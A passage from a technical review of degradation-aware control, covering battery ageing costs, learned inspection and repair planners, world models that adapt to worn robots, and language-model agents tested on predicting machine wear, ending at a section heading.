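Most controllers that account for ageing base its cost on the price of a new battery. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025), for example, spreads the replacement cost over the health a battery can lose before its life ends. If a battery costs $1,000 to replace and its life ends after it loses 20 percent of its health, each percentage point lost costs $50.

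Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, found that depreciation cost can be far too low a price for battery ageing. In their simulations, a mismatch between the price of ageing and the income lost to it cut lifetime profit by 30 to 50 percent, even though the optimiser had a perfect ageing model. The best price was about six times the depreciation cost, or three times with 5 percent interest.

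The reason is what happens when the battery wears out. If the owner immediately buys another, the replacement cost is the right basis, as it was for the robot arm's part. The simulation by Kumtepeli and colleagues ends when the battery does, so each percent lost costs all the income it would have earned. Real owners are probably somewhere in between, because they can buy another battery, but perhaps not at once, and trading may pay less by then.

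Holtorf and Shin (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, calculate the price of ageing instead of choosing it. Because health only falls, they use it in place of time and work backwards from the end of the battery's life. They assign no value to a battery at 80 percent health. A battery slightly above that is worth the income from one more trading interval plus the value of its remaining health. Repeating this step 100 times gives the value of a new battery. The controller then needs to look only one interval ahead, because the value of the remaining health includes income from later intervals. Reinforcement learning would have to simulate whole battery lives to learn the same values. Simulating one life took more than 24 hours on their computer, while the entire backward calculation took 8 hours.

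With French prices from 2022 onwards, this controller earned over 25 percent more than one with a constant ageing price, and over 10 percent more than a stronger version of that controller that also returned the battery to half charge after every interval. Holtorf and Shin had fitted their market model to 2021, so the gain held when prices changed, but the battery aged by the same equations throughout.

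### Charging vehicles

Vehicle controllers have to weigh battery ageing against both money and the driver's time. *Managing Charging Induced Grid Stress and Battery Degradation in Electric Taxi Fleets* (2025) gives its controller the charge level and health of every taxi's battery. It multiplies the capacity lost across the fleet by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) raises the ageing cost of car batteries when electricity is cheap and lowers it when electricity is expensive, so the building draws on the cars mainly when doing so pays well.

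*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning for Health-Aware Fast Charging of Lithium-ion Batteries* (2026) uses a voltage limit instead of a penalty for ageing. Charging must stop at this limit, which depends on the battery's health. Chalmers' *AI extends EV battery lifetime by nearly 23 percent* reports the nearly 23 percent gain with no increase in charging time. The researchers checked the link between health and voltage on real cells, but the lifetime gain comes from simulation.

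### Scoring with a different model

A controller can exploit errors in the ageing model it trains on, and scoring it with the same model won't reveal them. Srinivasa and colleagues partly guarded against this by training on step-by-step penalties for the open cycle and scoring afterwards by full cycle counting. The learned controller caused less ageing than two simple rules for eight of nine pairs of simulated batteries. For the ninth pair, it had the best training reward but caused the most ageing, 24 percent more than the better rule.

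That check changes how the cycles are counted but keeps the assumed relation between depth and ageing, as do the tests by Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues. Neves and colleagues used the same ageing model for training and scoring. That model was trained on data from cells cycled to failure in a laboratory, which probably show little about how a battery ages over ten years on a garage wall. They had two other models available, and could easily have tested the 20 percent gain by scoring both controllers with the physics simulation.

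### A year on real cells

Reniers and colleagues ran real cells for 347 days, two on each schedule. An optimiser had calculated the schedules in advance from known Belgian prices. No controller learned anything, but the experiment shows whether putting a price on ageing protects a real battery.

| Schedule | Capacity lost in a year | Income, highest = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores ageing | 14% | 100 |
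| Simple fee for energy and power | 2.5% | 80 |
| Physics-based ageing model | 1.7% | 94 |

If the cells kept losing capacity at the same rate, they would reach a 20 percent loss after about 1.4, 8.2 and 11.7 years under the three schedules, and earn roughly €17, €76 and €129 per kilowatt-hour of capacity by then. Assuming a constant rate is risky because batteries can start to fade faster late in life, but the gap between the first schedule and the others is too large for that to matter much.

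The simple fee reduced ageing only by making the battery trade less. Reniers and colleagues also kept the cells on the fee-based schedule between 10 and 90 percent charge, but they still aged as much per cycle as cells on the schedule that ignored ageing. The physics-based schedule reduced ageing per cycle too, by resting the cells nearly empty and charging them slowly. It also forecast the whole business case with an error of 13 percent instead of 170.

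The same equipment could test a learned controller. If the simulation is right, batteries run by the two controllers of Neves and colleagues would lose about 2.1 and 1.8 percent of their capacity a year. That difference is less than half of what Reniers and colleagues measured between their two gentler schedules, so the test would need more cells or a second year.

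## Learned planners that schedule inspection and repair

Battery controllers wear down their batteries as a side effect of trading. For the owner of a bridge, a wind farm or a factory, the whole problem can be deciding when to inspect each part as it deteriorates, and when to repair or replace it. Alaska Airlines set its inspection intervals by lengthening them one step at a time. A planner can instead calculate a schedule from how fast the parts wear and what inspections, repairs and failures cost.

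### Condition classes and beliefs

These planners usually sort a part's condition into a few classes instead of tracking damage D as a continuous variable. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses three classes: no damage, major damage and failure. At each step, the planner can leave a part alone, inspect it or repair it. Without a repair, the part either stays in its class or moves to the next worse one. The study's four parts are invented and differ in how fast they wear and how much they cost to maintain.

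| Part | Chance per step that an undamaged part becomes damaged | Chance per step that a damaged part fails | Cost of inspection | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 28% | 22% | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 21% | 15% | 8 | 80 |
| 4 | 28% | 22% | 4 | 90 |

At these rates, an undamaged part lasts between 8 and 13 steps on average. Each step with the whole system down costs 750, and sending out a crew adds a fixed cost of 4.

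Inspections can be wrong, so this is a partially observable decision process, and the planner works with a belief, meaning the chances that a part is in each condition. Suppose part 1 has a 60 percent chance of being undamaged and a 40 percent chance of major damage. One step later, wear changes the chances to 49 percent undamaged, 46 percent damaged and 5 percent failed. An inspector then reports major damage, as inspectors do for 80 percent of damaged parts, 20 percent of undamaged ones and 5 percent of failed ones. Multiplying each chance by the matching percentage and rescaling to add up to 100 gives a new belief of 21 percent undamaged, 78 percent damaged and about 1 percent failed. If the inspector had reported no damage, the chance of major damage would have dropped to 10 percent. Without any inspection, the belief shifts towards failure at the assumed wear rate.

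### One agent for each part

A central planner would choose the actions for all four parts together, so it would have to compare 81 combinations at every step. With 20 parts, it would have to compare about 3.5 billion. Researchers therefore often train a separate agent for each part and reward all the agents for keeping the total cost low.

Bhustali and colleagues measured how much this separation hurts performance. They used a four-part system, small enough for a conventional solver to find a nearly optimal central plan, and varied how many parts had to work, from one (a parallel system) to all four (a series system). They trained nine learning methods, seven of which choose each part's action separately. They also tuned a simple rule that inspects the riskiest parts at fixed intervals and repairs those whose reading is bad enough.

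| Parts that must work | Cost of central plan | Best separate agents | Tuned rule | Average loss from acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 748 | 747 | 913 | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 304 | 309 | 359 | 2.2% |
| 2 of 4 | 139 | 144 | 159 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 50.4 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 10.3% |

The separate agents lose almost nothing when every part is needed, but lose more as redundancy among the parts increases. The best of these agents still cost 9 to 24 percent less than the tuned rule.

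The table understates the losses because it compares each method's best run out of ten with the central plan. In the parallel system, the typical run of the seven methods cost about 16 percent more than the central plan. Two runs of one method cost 222, the same as never repairing anything, so those agents apparently never learned to repair. The solver had also not finished after 48 hours, so the true optimum for the parallel system could be as low as about 44.

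### Why separate agents lose money

An agent in a series system can decide almost entirely from the condition of its own part, because any failed part stops the system. In a parallel system, a repair is worthwhile only if the other parts are likely to fail, so the right action for one part depends on what the other agents do.

Bhustali and colleagues show the problem with two parts that have both failed. Suppose the repairs cost 30 and 50 and a system failure costs 750. In a parallel system, the best choice is to repair only the cheaper part. But some learning methods give each agent its own score for each action and add the scores up. If the other agent repairs half the time during training, a repair prevents the failure the rest of the time, so it seems worth 375 on average. That is far more than either repair costs, so both agents repair and spend 80 instead of 30. In a series system,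 a repair helps only when the other agent also repairs, which is also worth 375 on average. The agents therefore learn the same scores in both systems, although repairing both parts is right only in the series system. The two methods that combine scores roughly this way lost 12.5 and 15.4 percent in the parallel system.

Sharing information does not fully solve the problem. One method gave every agent the beliefs about all four parts but let each choose its action independently, and it lost 6.8 percent. The agents maintained only part 2, while the central plan maintained parts 1 and 2 and let the two expensive parts fail. Learned planners that chose all four actions together lost about 1 percent, so most of the loss comes from choosing separately rather than from errors in learning.

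The best separate agents in the parallel system lost 6.3 percent. They coordinated by repairing parts 1 and 2 every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspected anything. A fixed timetable suits agents that can't communicate, because each can learn to rely on the other's repairs without knowing the other part's condition.

### Running harder before a repair

These agents can repair wear but can't slow it down. A planner that controls how hard the machine runs can also slow wear, but running gently isn't always best. For example, the model by Drent and colleagues sped up production when a maintenance date was near.

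The robot arm from earlier shows why. Suppose its part has D = 0.4 and a crew will replace the part in 30 days whatever its condition. Fast motion brings D to 0.47 by then, and slow motion brings it to 0.43. The crew throws the part away in either case, so slow motion saves nothing and completes 3,000 fewer tasks. The usual damage penalty would lead to the wrong choice here, because it penalizes the loss of service life that nobody will use. If D were 0.95 at the start, fast motion would take it past 1 before the crew arrived, and slow motion would be the right choice.

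In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) let the planner choose both the load and when to repair. The machine depends on a bearing whose condition falls into one of five working classes or a failure class. Each cycle earns 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5 depending on the load, a planned repair costs 6 and a breakdown costs 25. The resulting plan is to run the machine at the lowest load while the bearing is in the two healthiest classes, switch to the highest load as it wears, and repair it shortly before it would fail. In simulation, this plan earned 14,617, compared with 11,127 for the best fixed load.

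Running gently at first makes sense given the wear rates that Xu and colleagues estimated. A bearing stays in the best class for about 15 cycles at the lowest load but only about 2 at the highest, so it earns a total of about 18 in that class at the lowest load and about 3 at the highest.

The switch to the highest load is a less convincing example of using up a part before replacing it. A bearing in the third class has an estimated 54 percent chance per cycle of getting worse at the lowest load, but only 12 percent at the highest. The highest load earns more and wears the bearing more slowly, so the planner has nothing to trade off. This could be an accident of the data, because the study lists one bearing for each setting, and the lifetimes of nominally identical parts can differ by several times. The force on the bearing may also have contributed, since it was greatest at the slowest setting,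 at 12 kilonewtons compared with 10 at the fastest.

Most of the gain in income probably comes from planned repairs, which the fixed-load alternatives apparently lacked. If the planner always knew the bearing's true class, the published wear rates imply that income at the highest load would be about 0.13 per cycle without planned repairs and 1.02 with them. Varying the load as well would raise it to about 1.08. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because these rates imply higher totals for the fixed loads than Xu and colleagues report.

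The principle holds even though this experiment supports it only weakly. An evaluator who scored planners only on gentleness would mark down an arm for running fast before a scheduled replacement and the central plan of Bhustali and colleagues for letting two parts fail, although both choices are the cheapest available. A fairer test would change only the replacement date. A planner that takes damage into account should run the arm gently when the date is far off and harder when it is close, provided the part will last until then. One that ignores damage would run it hard in both cases, and an overcautious one would run it gently in both.

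### Replacement rules from renewal theory

Engineers were calculating replacement times long before anyone trained agents to do it. Renewal theory treats the machine's history as a series of part lives, each ending with a replacement that makes the machine as good as new. Moradi, Drent and colleagues (2026), in *Risk or Replace*, trace its use in maintenance to work by Barlow and Hunter in 1960. The aim is to minimise the long-run cost rate:

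cost rate = average cost per life / average length of a life

In *Leaf It to Renewal*, Koutas and Straub (2026) simulate parts that last 225 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If a planned replacement costs 10 and a failure costs 100, running every part until it fails costs 100/225, or 0.44 per hour. Replacing every part at about 137 hours costs only 0.08 per hour, even though it wastes a lot of useful life.

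A forecast of each part's remaining life allows a better rule. Suppose staff have an opportunity to replace the part every 10 hours. Waiting for the next one delays all later replacements by 10 hours, which saves 0.082 per hour, or 0.82 in total. It also risks a failure, which costs 90 more than a planned replacement. Staff should therefore replace the part once its chance of failing in the next 10 hours exceeds 0.82/90, or about 0.9 percent.

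Waiting only delays the purchase of a replacement. A common default is to divide the cost of a replacement by the cost of a failure, which gives a threshold of 10 percent. This is far too high, since it would be right only if waiting saved the whole price of the replacement.

Koutas and Straub found that their rule, with no tuning, cost almost as little as a version tuned on a million simulated lives. The simple threshold did equally well when tuned on that much data. With only ten recorded failures, tuning often made the rules worse because it fitted them to chance features of those ten lives. Few companies have thousands of recorded failures of a safety-critical part, so the untuned rule has a considerable advantage.

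Moradi and colleagues propose replacing a part when its wear comes within a safety margin of the failure level, with the margin set from that part's own estimated wear rate. In simulations where they could calculate the optimal belief-based policy exactly, their rule's cost was not statistically distinguishable from that policy's. They prove that the rule's disadvantage against a planner given the true wear rate shrinks to zero as lifetimes and costs grow large compared with the time between decisions.

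Simple rules are therefore probably enough for a single part when a replacement is as good as new, the wear readings or life forecasts are reasonably accurate, and staff get many chances to act during the part's life. In the bearing test by Lee and colleagues, for example, a basic threshold on remaining life would probably have prevented most of the failures that occurred under the learned agent.

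Scheduling is harder when several parts share costs. *Branching Out* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) extends the renewal rule to series systems in which one crew visit can cover several replacements. With two parts, the rule cut the cost rate by up to 35 percent compared with tuned thresholds. But it checks every combination of replacements and failures, up to 16 for two parts and about a million for ten. Learned agents are more attractive for systems of that size and for systems with redundant parts. It remains unclear how much better they are than a good rule, because the rule that Bhustali and colleagues' agents outperformed did not come from renewal theory, and *Leaf It to Renewal* compares its rule only with other simple rules.

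### What the designers supplied

Bhustali and colleagues chose the condition classes, set every cost, and gave each agent a belief about the parts' condition, calculated from the true wear rates and inspection accuracy. The agents therefore did not have to discover that parts deteriorate. They had to learn when a cost several steps away justifies paying for a repair now. Most of them learned this with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a horizon of only five steps, although the parts last longer than that. This is good evidence that learned planners can weigh slow damage when it is described to them, but little evidence about whether they would notice damage that nobody had described.

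Xu and colleagues supplied less information to their software, which worked out the condition classes from eleven statistics of the bearing's vibration and estimated a separate set of wear rates for each load. They still specified which load was in use, what a failure cost, and that a bearing never recovers. Without that last constraint, an ordinary version of the model had bearings returning to a healthier class about ten times per record.

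Giving a planner the wear rates can also hide a weakness in its plan. The best separate agents in the parallel system repaired parts 1 and 2 on a timetable and never inspected them. At the supplied rates, a freshly repaired part 2 has a 36 percent chance of failing within five steps. If the real part wore twice as fast, the chance would be 80 percent, but the agents would keep to the same timetable because, without inspections, they would still estimate wear from the supplied rates. The simulated parts always wore at those rates, so skipping inspections never hurt these agents' results.

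## Policies and world models that adapt to worn robots

The repair agents in the previous section were given the wear rates of their parts. These rates are rarely known for a robot in service, so its controller has to infer from the robot's movements that a motor has weakened or a joint has stiffened. Several research groups have built policies and world models that do this. They keep a worn robot working but don't make its parts last longer.

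### Estimating the health of each joint

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* trains a policy to control a robot with weak motors. Each joint's health value is the fraction of the commanded torque that it produces, so a joint with a health of 0.6 produces 6 units of torque when commanded to produce 10. The policy has no direct access to this value, so a small neural network called HealthNet estimates it from the last ten steps of commands and sensor readings, since a joint that keeps moving less than it should is probably weak. HealthNet learns to match the true values, which the simulator supplies during training. The policy receives the estimated health of every joint along with the usual sensor readings, and can shift effort from weak joints to strong ones.

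The researchers tested the policy in simulation on three walking robots (Walker, Go2 and Cassie) and a Panda arm. The weak joints had health values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0, and Go2 and Cassie had up to eight weak joints out of twelve. The table compares the policy with two others that had no health estimate. The walking figures are average rewards, and the arm figures are success rates.

| Task | Trained on a healthy robot | Trained on weak joints | Trained on weak joints, with health estimate |
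|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |
| Arm, stacking a cube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Training with weak joints alone helped only a little, so most of the gain comes from the health estimate. Information about which joint is weak also helps. With a single health number for the whole robot, the policy reached only 82 percent of its full performance. The gains are averages, and in about 16 percent of the tested conditions on Cassie and 18 percent on the arm, the new policy did no better than the one trained on a healthy robot.

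### What the simulation leaves out

The simulator sets the health values, usually for a whole episode, and nothing the robot does changes them. A policy that stamps starts the next episode with joints as healthy as those of a policy that steps softly, so training can't teach the robot to step softly. By contrast, Wu and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for longer tool life, scoring it on the stress that its own movements caused. The HealthNet researchers leave health that changes over time, and tests on real robots, to future work.

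Coping with wear can even speed it up. Suppose the policy spares a weak joint by putting 20 percent more stress on a healthy one. With the exponent of 5 from the earlier example, the healthy joint then wears about 2.5 times as fast. This might still be worthwhile if it keeps the weak joint from failing, but the simulation can't show whether it is, because it doesn't track wear on either joint.

The tests also start at a late stage of wear, since the mildest fault removes 30 percent of a joint's strength. To help a robot avoid damage, HealthNet would have to detect much smaller losses, perhaps as small as 2 percent.

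### How a world model goes stale

A world model has a further problem because it learns from the robot's past experience. DreamerV3, a widely used model-based agent, stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps training its world model on samples from that buffer. When a motor weakens, nearly all the data in the buffer still comes from when the motor was strong.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple estimation problem to show when old data mislead. Suppose a robot has n_old readings from before a change and n_new from after it, and wants to estimate one property of its motor. If M is the size of the change, measured in units of the noise in one reading, the best weight for the old data is

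(1/n_new) / (M² + 1/n_old + 1/n_new)

With 10,000 old readings and 100 new ones, the best weight for the old readings is 95 percent after a change of 0.02, 50 percent after a change of 0.1 and 4 percent after a change of 0.5. A model that weights all readings equally gives the old ones 99 percent in every case, which is close to the best weight only for the smallest change.

### Discarding old data after a sudden change

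Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, added a detector to DreamerV3 that uses the world model's own prediction error. Every 100 frames of simulation, it takes these steps:

1. It compares the current error with a baseline of 100 earlier values, skipping the most recent few. The difference, divided by the baseline's standard deviation, is z.
2. It adds z − 0.5 to a running score, which can't fall below 0.
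3. If the score passes 8, it reports a change.

If the error jumps by three standard deviations, for example, the score grows by 2.5 with each value and passes 8 at the fourth, 400 frames after the jump. The baseline moves because the agent's error changes as it learns, even when the robot stays the same, so a fixed baseline would give false alarms.

After an alarm, the agent cuts its replay buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the newest 10,000 but keeps what its networks have learned. Yang compared this with keeping all the data and with resetting the part of the model that predicts motion. The simulated robot had just learned to walk, with a reward of about 900, when gravity doubled or its motors lost half their strength.

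| Change | Frames after the change | All data kept | Old data discarded | Model restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The robot recovered fastest when the agent discarded old data, but it regained only about half its earlier reward. The agent that kept all its data didn't recover at all within 90,000 frames.

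In these runs Yang triggered the response at the known moment of the change, so the comparison doesn't test the detector. Yang reports results with the detector triggering the response only for doubled gravity. In all three of those runs, the detector raised the alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no false alarms before it. Yang calls the halved motor strength an analogue of wear, but the drop happens between one frame and the next, and real motors seldom lose that much strength so suddenly.

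### Would slow wear escape the detector?

Yang didn't test gradual change and lists it as future work, but the detector's settings allow a rough calculation. The baseline values are about 55 updates old on average, so if the error rises steadily, the current value is above the baseline by about 55 updates' worth of increase. The score builds up only if z averages more than 0.5, so the error has to rise by about 1 percent of its normal noise per update.

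Suppose that halving the motors' strength raises the error by 20 times the normal noise. The detector raises the alarm at the next update if the strength halves at once. If the loss is spread over 100 hours of walking, it spans 144,000 updates of 2.5 simulated seconds each, and the error rises about 70 times too slowly for the detector's score to build up. By a standard approximation for this kind of test, the alarm would then go off only about a tenth more often than on a robot that didn't wear, so nearly every alarm would be false. The real error might rise even less, because the world model keeps training and can partly follow the wear.

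This detector would therefore very probably miss slow wear. A longer baseline would help, since small windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones (*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, 2026). But even with a baseline ten times as long, the error would have to rise about seven times as fast as in this example for the detector to catch the wear.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), after a DreamerV3 agent finishes training, software compares its predictions with what happens. The prediction error of a fully trained model stays roughly flat, so a simple fixed threshold is enough to detect anything abnormal. If the model stayed unchanged, slow wear that raised its error would eventually push the error past that threshold.

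Failing to detect a change may do little harm if an agent only has to keep performing its task. When Yang raised gravity by 50 percent instead of doubling it, the agent that kept all its data recovered to about 900, while the one that discarded old data reached only about 716. An agent can probably adapt to very slow wear through ordinary training. But a moving baseline erases the evidence of how much the robot has changed in total, which an agent needs to protect its joints.

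### Wear that lowers the prediction error

A weaker motor can make a world model look more accurate. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot with weak motors moves less, and the model makes smaller errors about smaller movements. Yang's detector reacts only to rising error, so it would miss such a fault even if it appeared suddenly. In tests with the weakest faults, a detector based on total prediction error scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The problem may be smaller for walking robots, which stumble when their motors weaken.

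The ACTUS method leaves the world model unchanged and uses it to predict what the camera would have shown if, say, a motor had lost 20 percent of its strength or a joint had slipped by 10 degrees. It picks the fault whose prediction best matches what the camera showed and adjusts later commands to compensate for it. On a real arm with its base joint 10 degrees off, ACTUS estimated 10.1 degrees, although the joint sensors showed nothing wrong. The correction reduced the arm's typical reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3–5.5 millimetres. In a simulation where motor strength faded during the task, a version of ACTUS that tracks changing faults raised the success rate by 26.6 percentage points.

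Because the world model stays frozen, it can't adapt to wear, and the estimated fault should grow as the robot deteriorates. But the real arm also behaved slightly differently from one session to the next, so the researchers measured each fault against normal movements from the same session. Wear from earlier sessions would affect those movements too, so the estimate would not include it. Tracking wear over months would require a reference from when the robot was new and a way to separate wear from ordinary variation between sessions.

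### A limit on total change

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, analyse gradual change mathematically. A robot's dynamics, the rule that turns its state and action into its next state, may differ from one episode to the next. If fₙ stands for the dynamics in episode n, the total change must stay within a limit P, called the variation budget:

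‖f₂ − f₁‖ + ‖f₃ − f₂‖ + … ≤ P

Iten and colleagues' world model is a Gaussian process, which gives a margin of error with every prediction. More data narrow that margin even when the data are out of date, so a model trained on all the data can make wrong predictions with narrow margins of error. They therefore keep at most p episodes of data, either emptying the buffer every p episodes or dropping the oldest episode to make room for each new one.

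They measure performance by dynamic regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best policy for each episode. Over N episodes, leaving out some slower-growing factors, the regret is at most of the order of

N/√p + p^(3/2)·P

The first term is the penalty for having little data, and the second is for using outdated data. Keeping four times as many episodes halves the first and multiplies the second by eight.

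With the best choice of p, this formula guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A robot that wears by the same amount in every episode doesn't meet that condition. In the tests, motor strength decayed towards a floor, such as 20 or 30 percent of the original, so the changes became smaller over time, whereas fatigue cracks grow faster over time.

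The method also worked on real hardware. A radio-controlled car learned to park by sliding into place. From the 14th episode, software gradually lowered the car's maximum throttle. After 30 episodes, the agent that regularly emptied its buffer could still park the car, but the agent trained on all its data couldn't.

The budget limits the size of the change but doesn't specify its cause, so in principle the agent's actions could contribute. The rest of the analysis treats the change as given, and the error from drift is the same for every policy. In the tests, the decay depends only on the episode number, so a careful driver loses throttle as fast as a reckless one. Research on gradual change commonly treats it as independent of the agent's actions. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026), for example, tests a controller under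 a slow drift meant to resemble heating motors or changing stiffness, and the controller's actions don't affect that drift.

Dynamic regret would also leave out damage the agent causes, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the robot in its current condition. If the robot described by Chandak and colleagues runs every day, it ruins its motors but has zero dynamic regret, because running always earns more reward that day.

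### When old data are worth keeping

Iten and colleagues discard old data on a schedule, and Yang discards it after an alarm. Yang and colleagues tested when discarding old data helps. They trained DreamerV3 on a simulated walking robot using all its data, only the newest 10,000 transitions, or a more varied sample of its whole history. The table gives the average reward over five runs after the change.

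| Change | All data | Newest 10,000 | Varied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data helped after a large permanent change, but it hurt when the old conditions returned or when nothing changed. It still hurt when the motors lost 40 percent of their strength, and began to help at 50 percent. The varied sample was the safest choice after a change, but it lowered reward by 120 points when nothing changed.

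These results matter for robots that get repaired, because replacing a worn part makes the robot behave as it did when it was new. An agent that has discarded its early data then has to relearn those dynamics. A factory that replaces motors regularly should probably keep the old data and label them with the robot's condition at the time.

Only one of the tests resembles slow wear. In that test, the friction between the robot and the ground gradually decreased, and the agent that used recent data earned 94 points more than the agent that used all the data. The standard error was 58, so the difference could be due to chance.

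Yang and colleagues also tried to choose between the two strategies automatically by measuring how strongly each joint responded to commands. Their software detected the halved motor strength within one episode in all five runs, but recommended the better strategy in only three. The measured response could also drift when the motors hadn't changed, since it depends partly on how the robot moves, so a maintenance system that relied on it could report wear when only the gait had changed.

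### Fast and slow adaptation

A world model can also adapt without retraining. In *ε-WM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that corrects its predictions with two memories. The fast memory reacts to each prediction error and loses a fifth of its content at every step. The slow memory adds up errors over many steps and doesn't decay. A bump therefore affects mainly the fast memory, while a heavy object in the gripper affects both.

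The model reads 64 steps of recent motion and predicts the next 40, which cover two seconds. On five simulated datasets, its average error was 16 to 34 percent lower than that of the best of ten other models. On recordings of real aircraft with engine or control-surface faults, it was at least 13 percent lower. Removing the fast memory raised the error at the first predicted step by 5 to 61 percent, and removing the slow memory raised the error at the last step by 10 to 38 percent.

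"Slow" here means a timescale of seconds. The model clears both memories before each new stretch of 64 steps, so it keeps no record of how the robot has changed since last month and can only detect a weak joint afresh every few seconds. While predicting, it also holds the slow memory fixed whatever actions the planner is considering, so the imagined robot ends up in the same condition after a violent plan as after a gentle one.

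This design is sensible for two-second predictions because almost nothing wears noticeably in that time. For the same reason, training a model only to predict the next two seconds gives it practically no training signal about wear. The same applies to the model in *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025), which updates continuously and is designed to follow gradual drift as well as sudden shifts. Following drift keeps predictions accurate, but it doesn't give a planner information about which actions cause the drift.

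### Predicting the wear that a plan causes

To predict the wear from its own plan, a world model would need a health value for each part that it keeps from one episode to the next, and a rule for how actions change it:

health after = health before − wear(load, health before)

HealthNet or ACTUS could supply the starting health value. The model would then apply the rule at every step of an imagined plan, so a rough plan would end with less health than a gentle one. The hand-written planner from Li and colleagues updates each joint's remaining life only between movements, so the value stays fixed while the planner searches for a path.

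The wear function is hard to learn because each action causes so little wear. With the lifetimes from the earlier arm example, a motor that loses 20 percent of its strength evenly over its life gets 0.5 percent weaker in 10,000 fast tasks and 0.2 percent weaker in 10,000 slow ones. No sensor could detect the effect of a single task, so the model has to learn from changes over weeks or months. Engineers could instead derive the wear function from a stress calculation, as Wu and colleagues did for their plastic tools, and correct it with long-term measurements.

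The data also have to include different ways of using the robot. If an arm always works at the same speed, its record shows that it gets weaker but not whether speed is the reason. Chandak and colleagues' framework fits this problem because the next day's robot depends on both the current robot and what it did. Their method predicts future rewards and doesn't estimate wear, but wear data would need the same variety. A fleet could provide it if some robots worked fast and others slowly under similar conditions, which would also help separate the effect of use from corrosion and other outside causes.

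The planner would also need a damage price on the predicted loss of health, which none of these experiments included.

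## Language models asked to predict wear

A world model that predicts the wear its plans would cause needs a formula for how the machine wears, and engineers can now ask an agent built on a language model to find one. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The agent can also write programs, run them and act on the results, so it can analyse a machine's sensor records much as an engineer would. In several recent tests, researchers asked such agents questions about wear and faults.

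### Building a predictor in two hours

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) combines 24 public datasets into a test called NextUnit-Bench. Thirteen of the datasets directly concern wear, including the remaining useful life of bearings and jet engines, the wear of milling cutters and the capacity of battery cells. The others are for diagnosing faults or giving early warnings. In each of 58 tasks, a language-model agent receives records from some machines, together with the correct answers, and has two hours to write a program that predicts the answers from the records. Chen and colleagues then run the program on records from machines the agent has never seen.

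They compare its error E with a baseline B, the average error of two simple standard models:

score = 100·(1 − E/B), or 0 if the program is worse than the baseline

If the baseline is off by 40 hours on average and the agent's program by 24, the score is 40. A score of 50 means the agent removed half the baseline's error.

| Agent | Average score | Programs worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
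| GPT-6 Astra | 43.0 | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.7 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.1 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.8 | 20.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 16.5 | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 14.3 | 27.6% |

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are small enough to run on a factory's own computers. Conventional software that searches automatically through standard models scored 18.7 at best.

The last column matters because the score stops at zero, so a program slightly worse than the baseline gets the same score as one that is far worse. When Chen and colleagues let scores fall as low as −100, Astra's average dropped from 43.0 to 33.8, while Kimi's dropped only to 37.7. Astra produced five programs worse than the baseline, but some of them must have been far worse. A maintenance crew relying on one of those could replace a part long after it failed.

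Chen and colleagues also had Astra implement methods from 20 published papers and compared them with programs Astra had designed for the same tasks. The published methods did better in only 6 of 30 comparisons on four datasets. The test isn't quite independent, because Astra wrote both programs in each comparison and another language model judged whether the implementations were faithful. Under the papers' own rules, Astra reproduced the published accuracy in 8 of 14 attempts, so some of the implementations may be weaker than the originals.

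Those rules can also make a method look more accurate than it is. Papers on a well-known set of simulated jet engines commonly treat any engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125. Chen and colleagues tested four methods this way, and three had errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When the methods had to predict the true remaining life of the same engines, all four had errors of 31 to 37 cycles. With the cap, a method never has to distinguish an engine with 300 cycles left from one with 150, although gentler use could still save a lot of life at that stage.

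### Where the best agent's advantage came from

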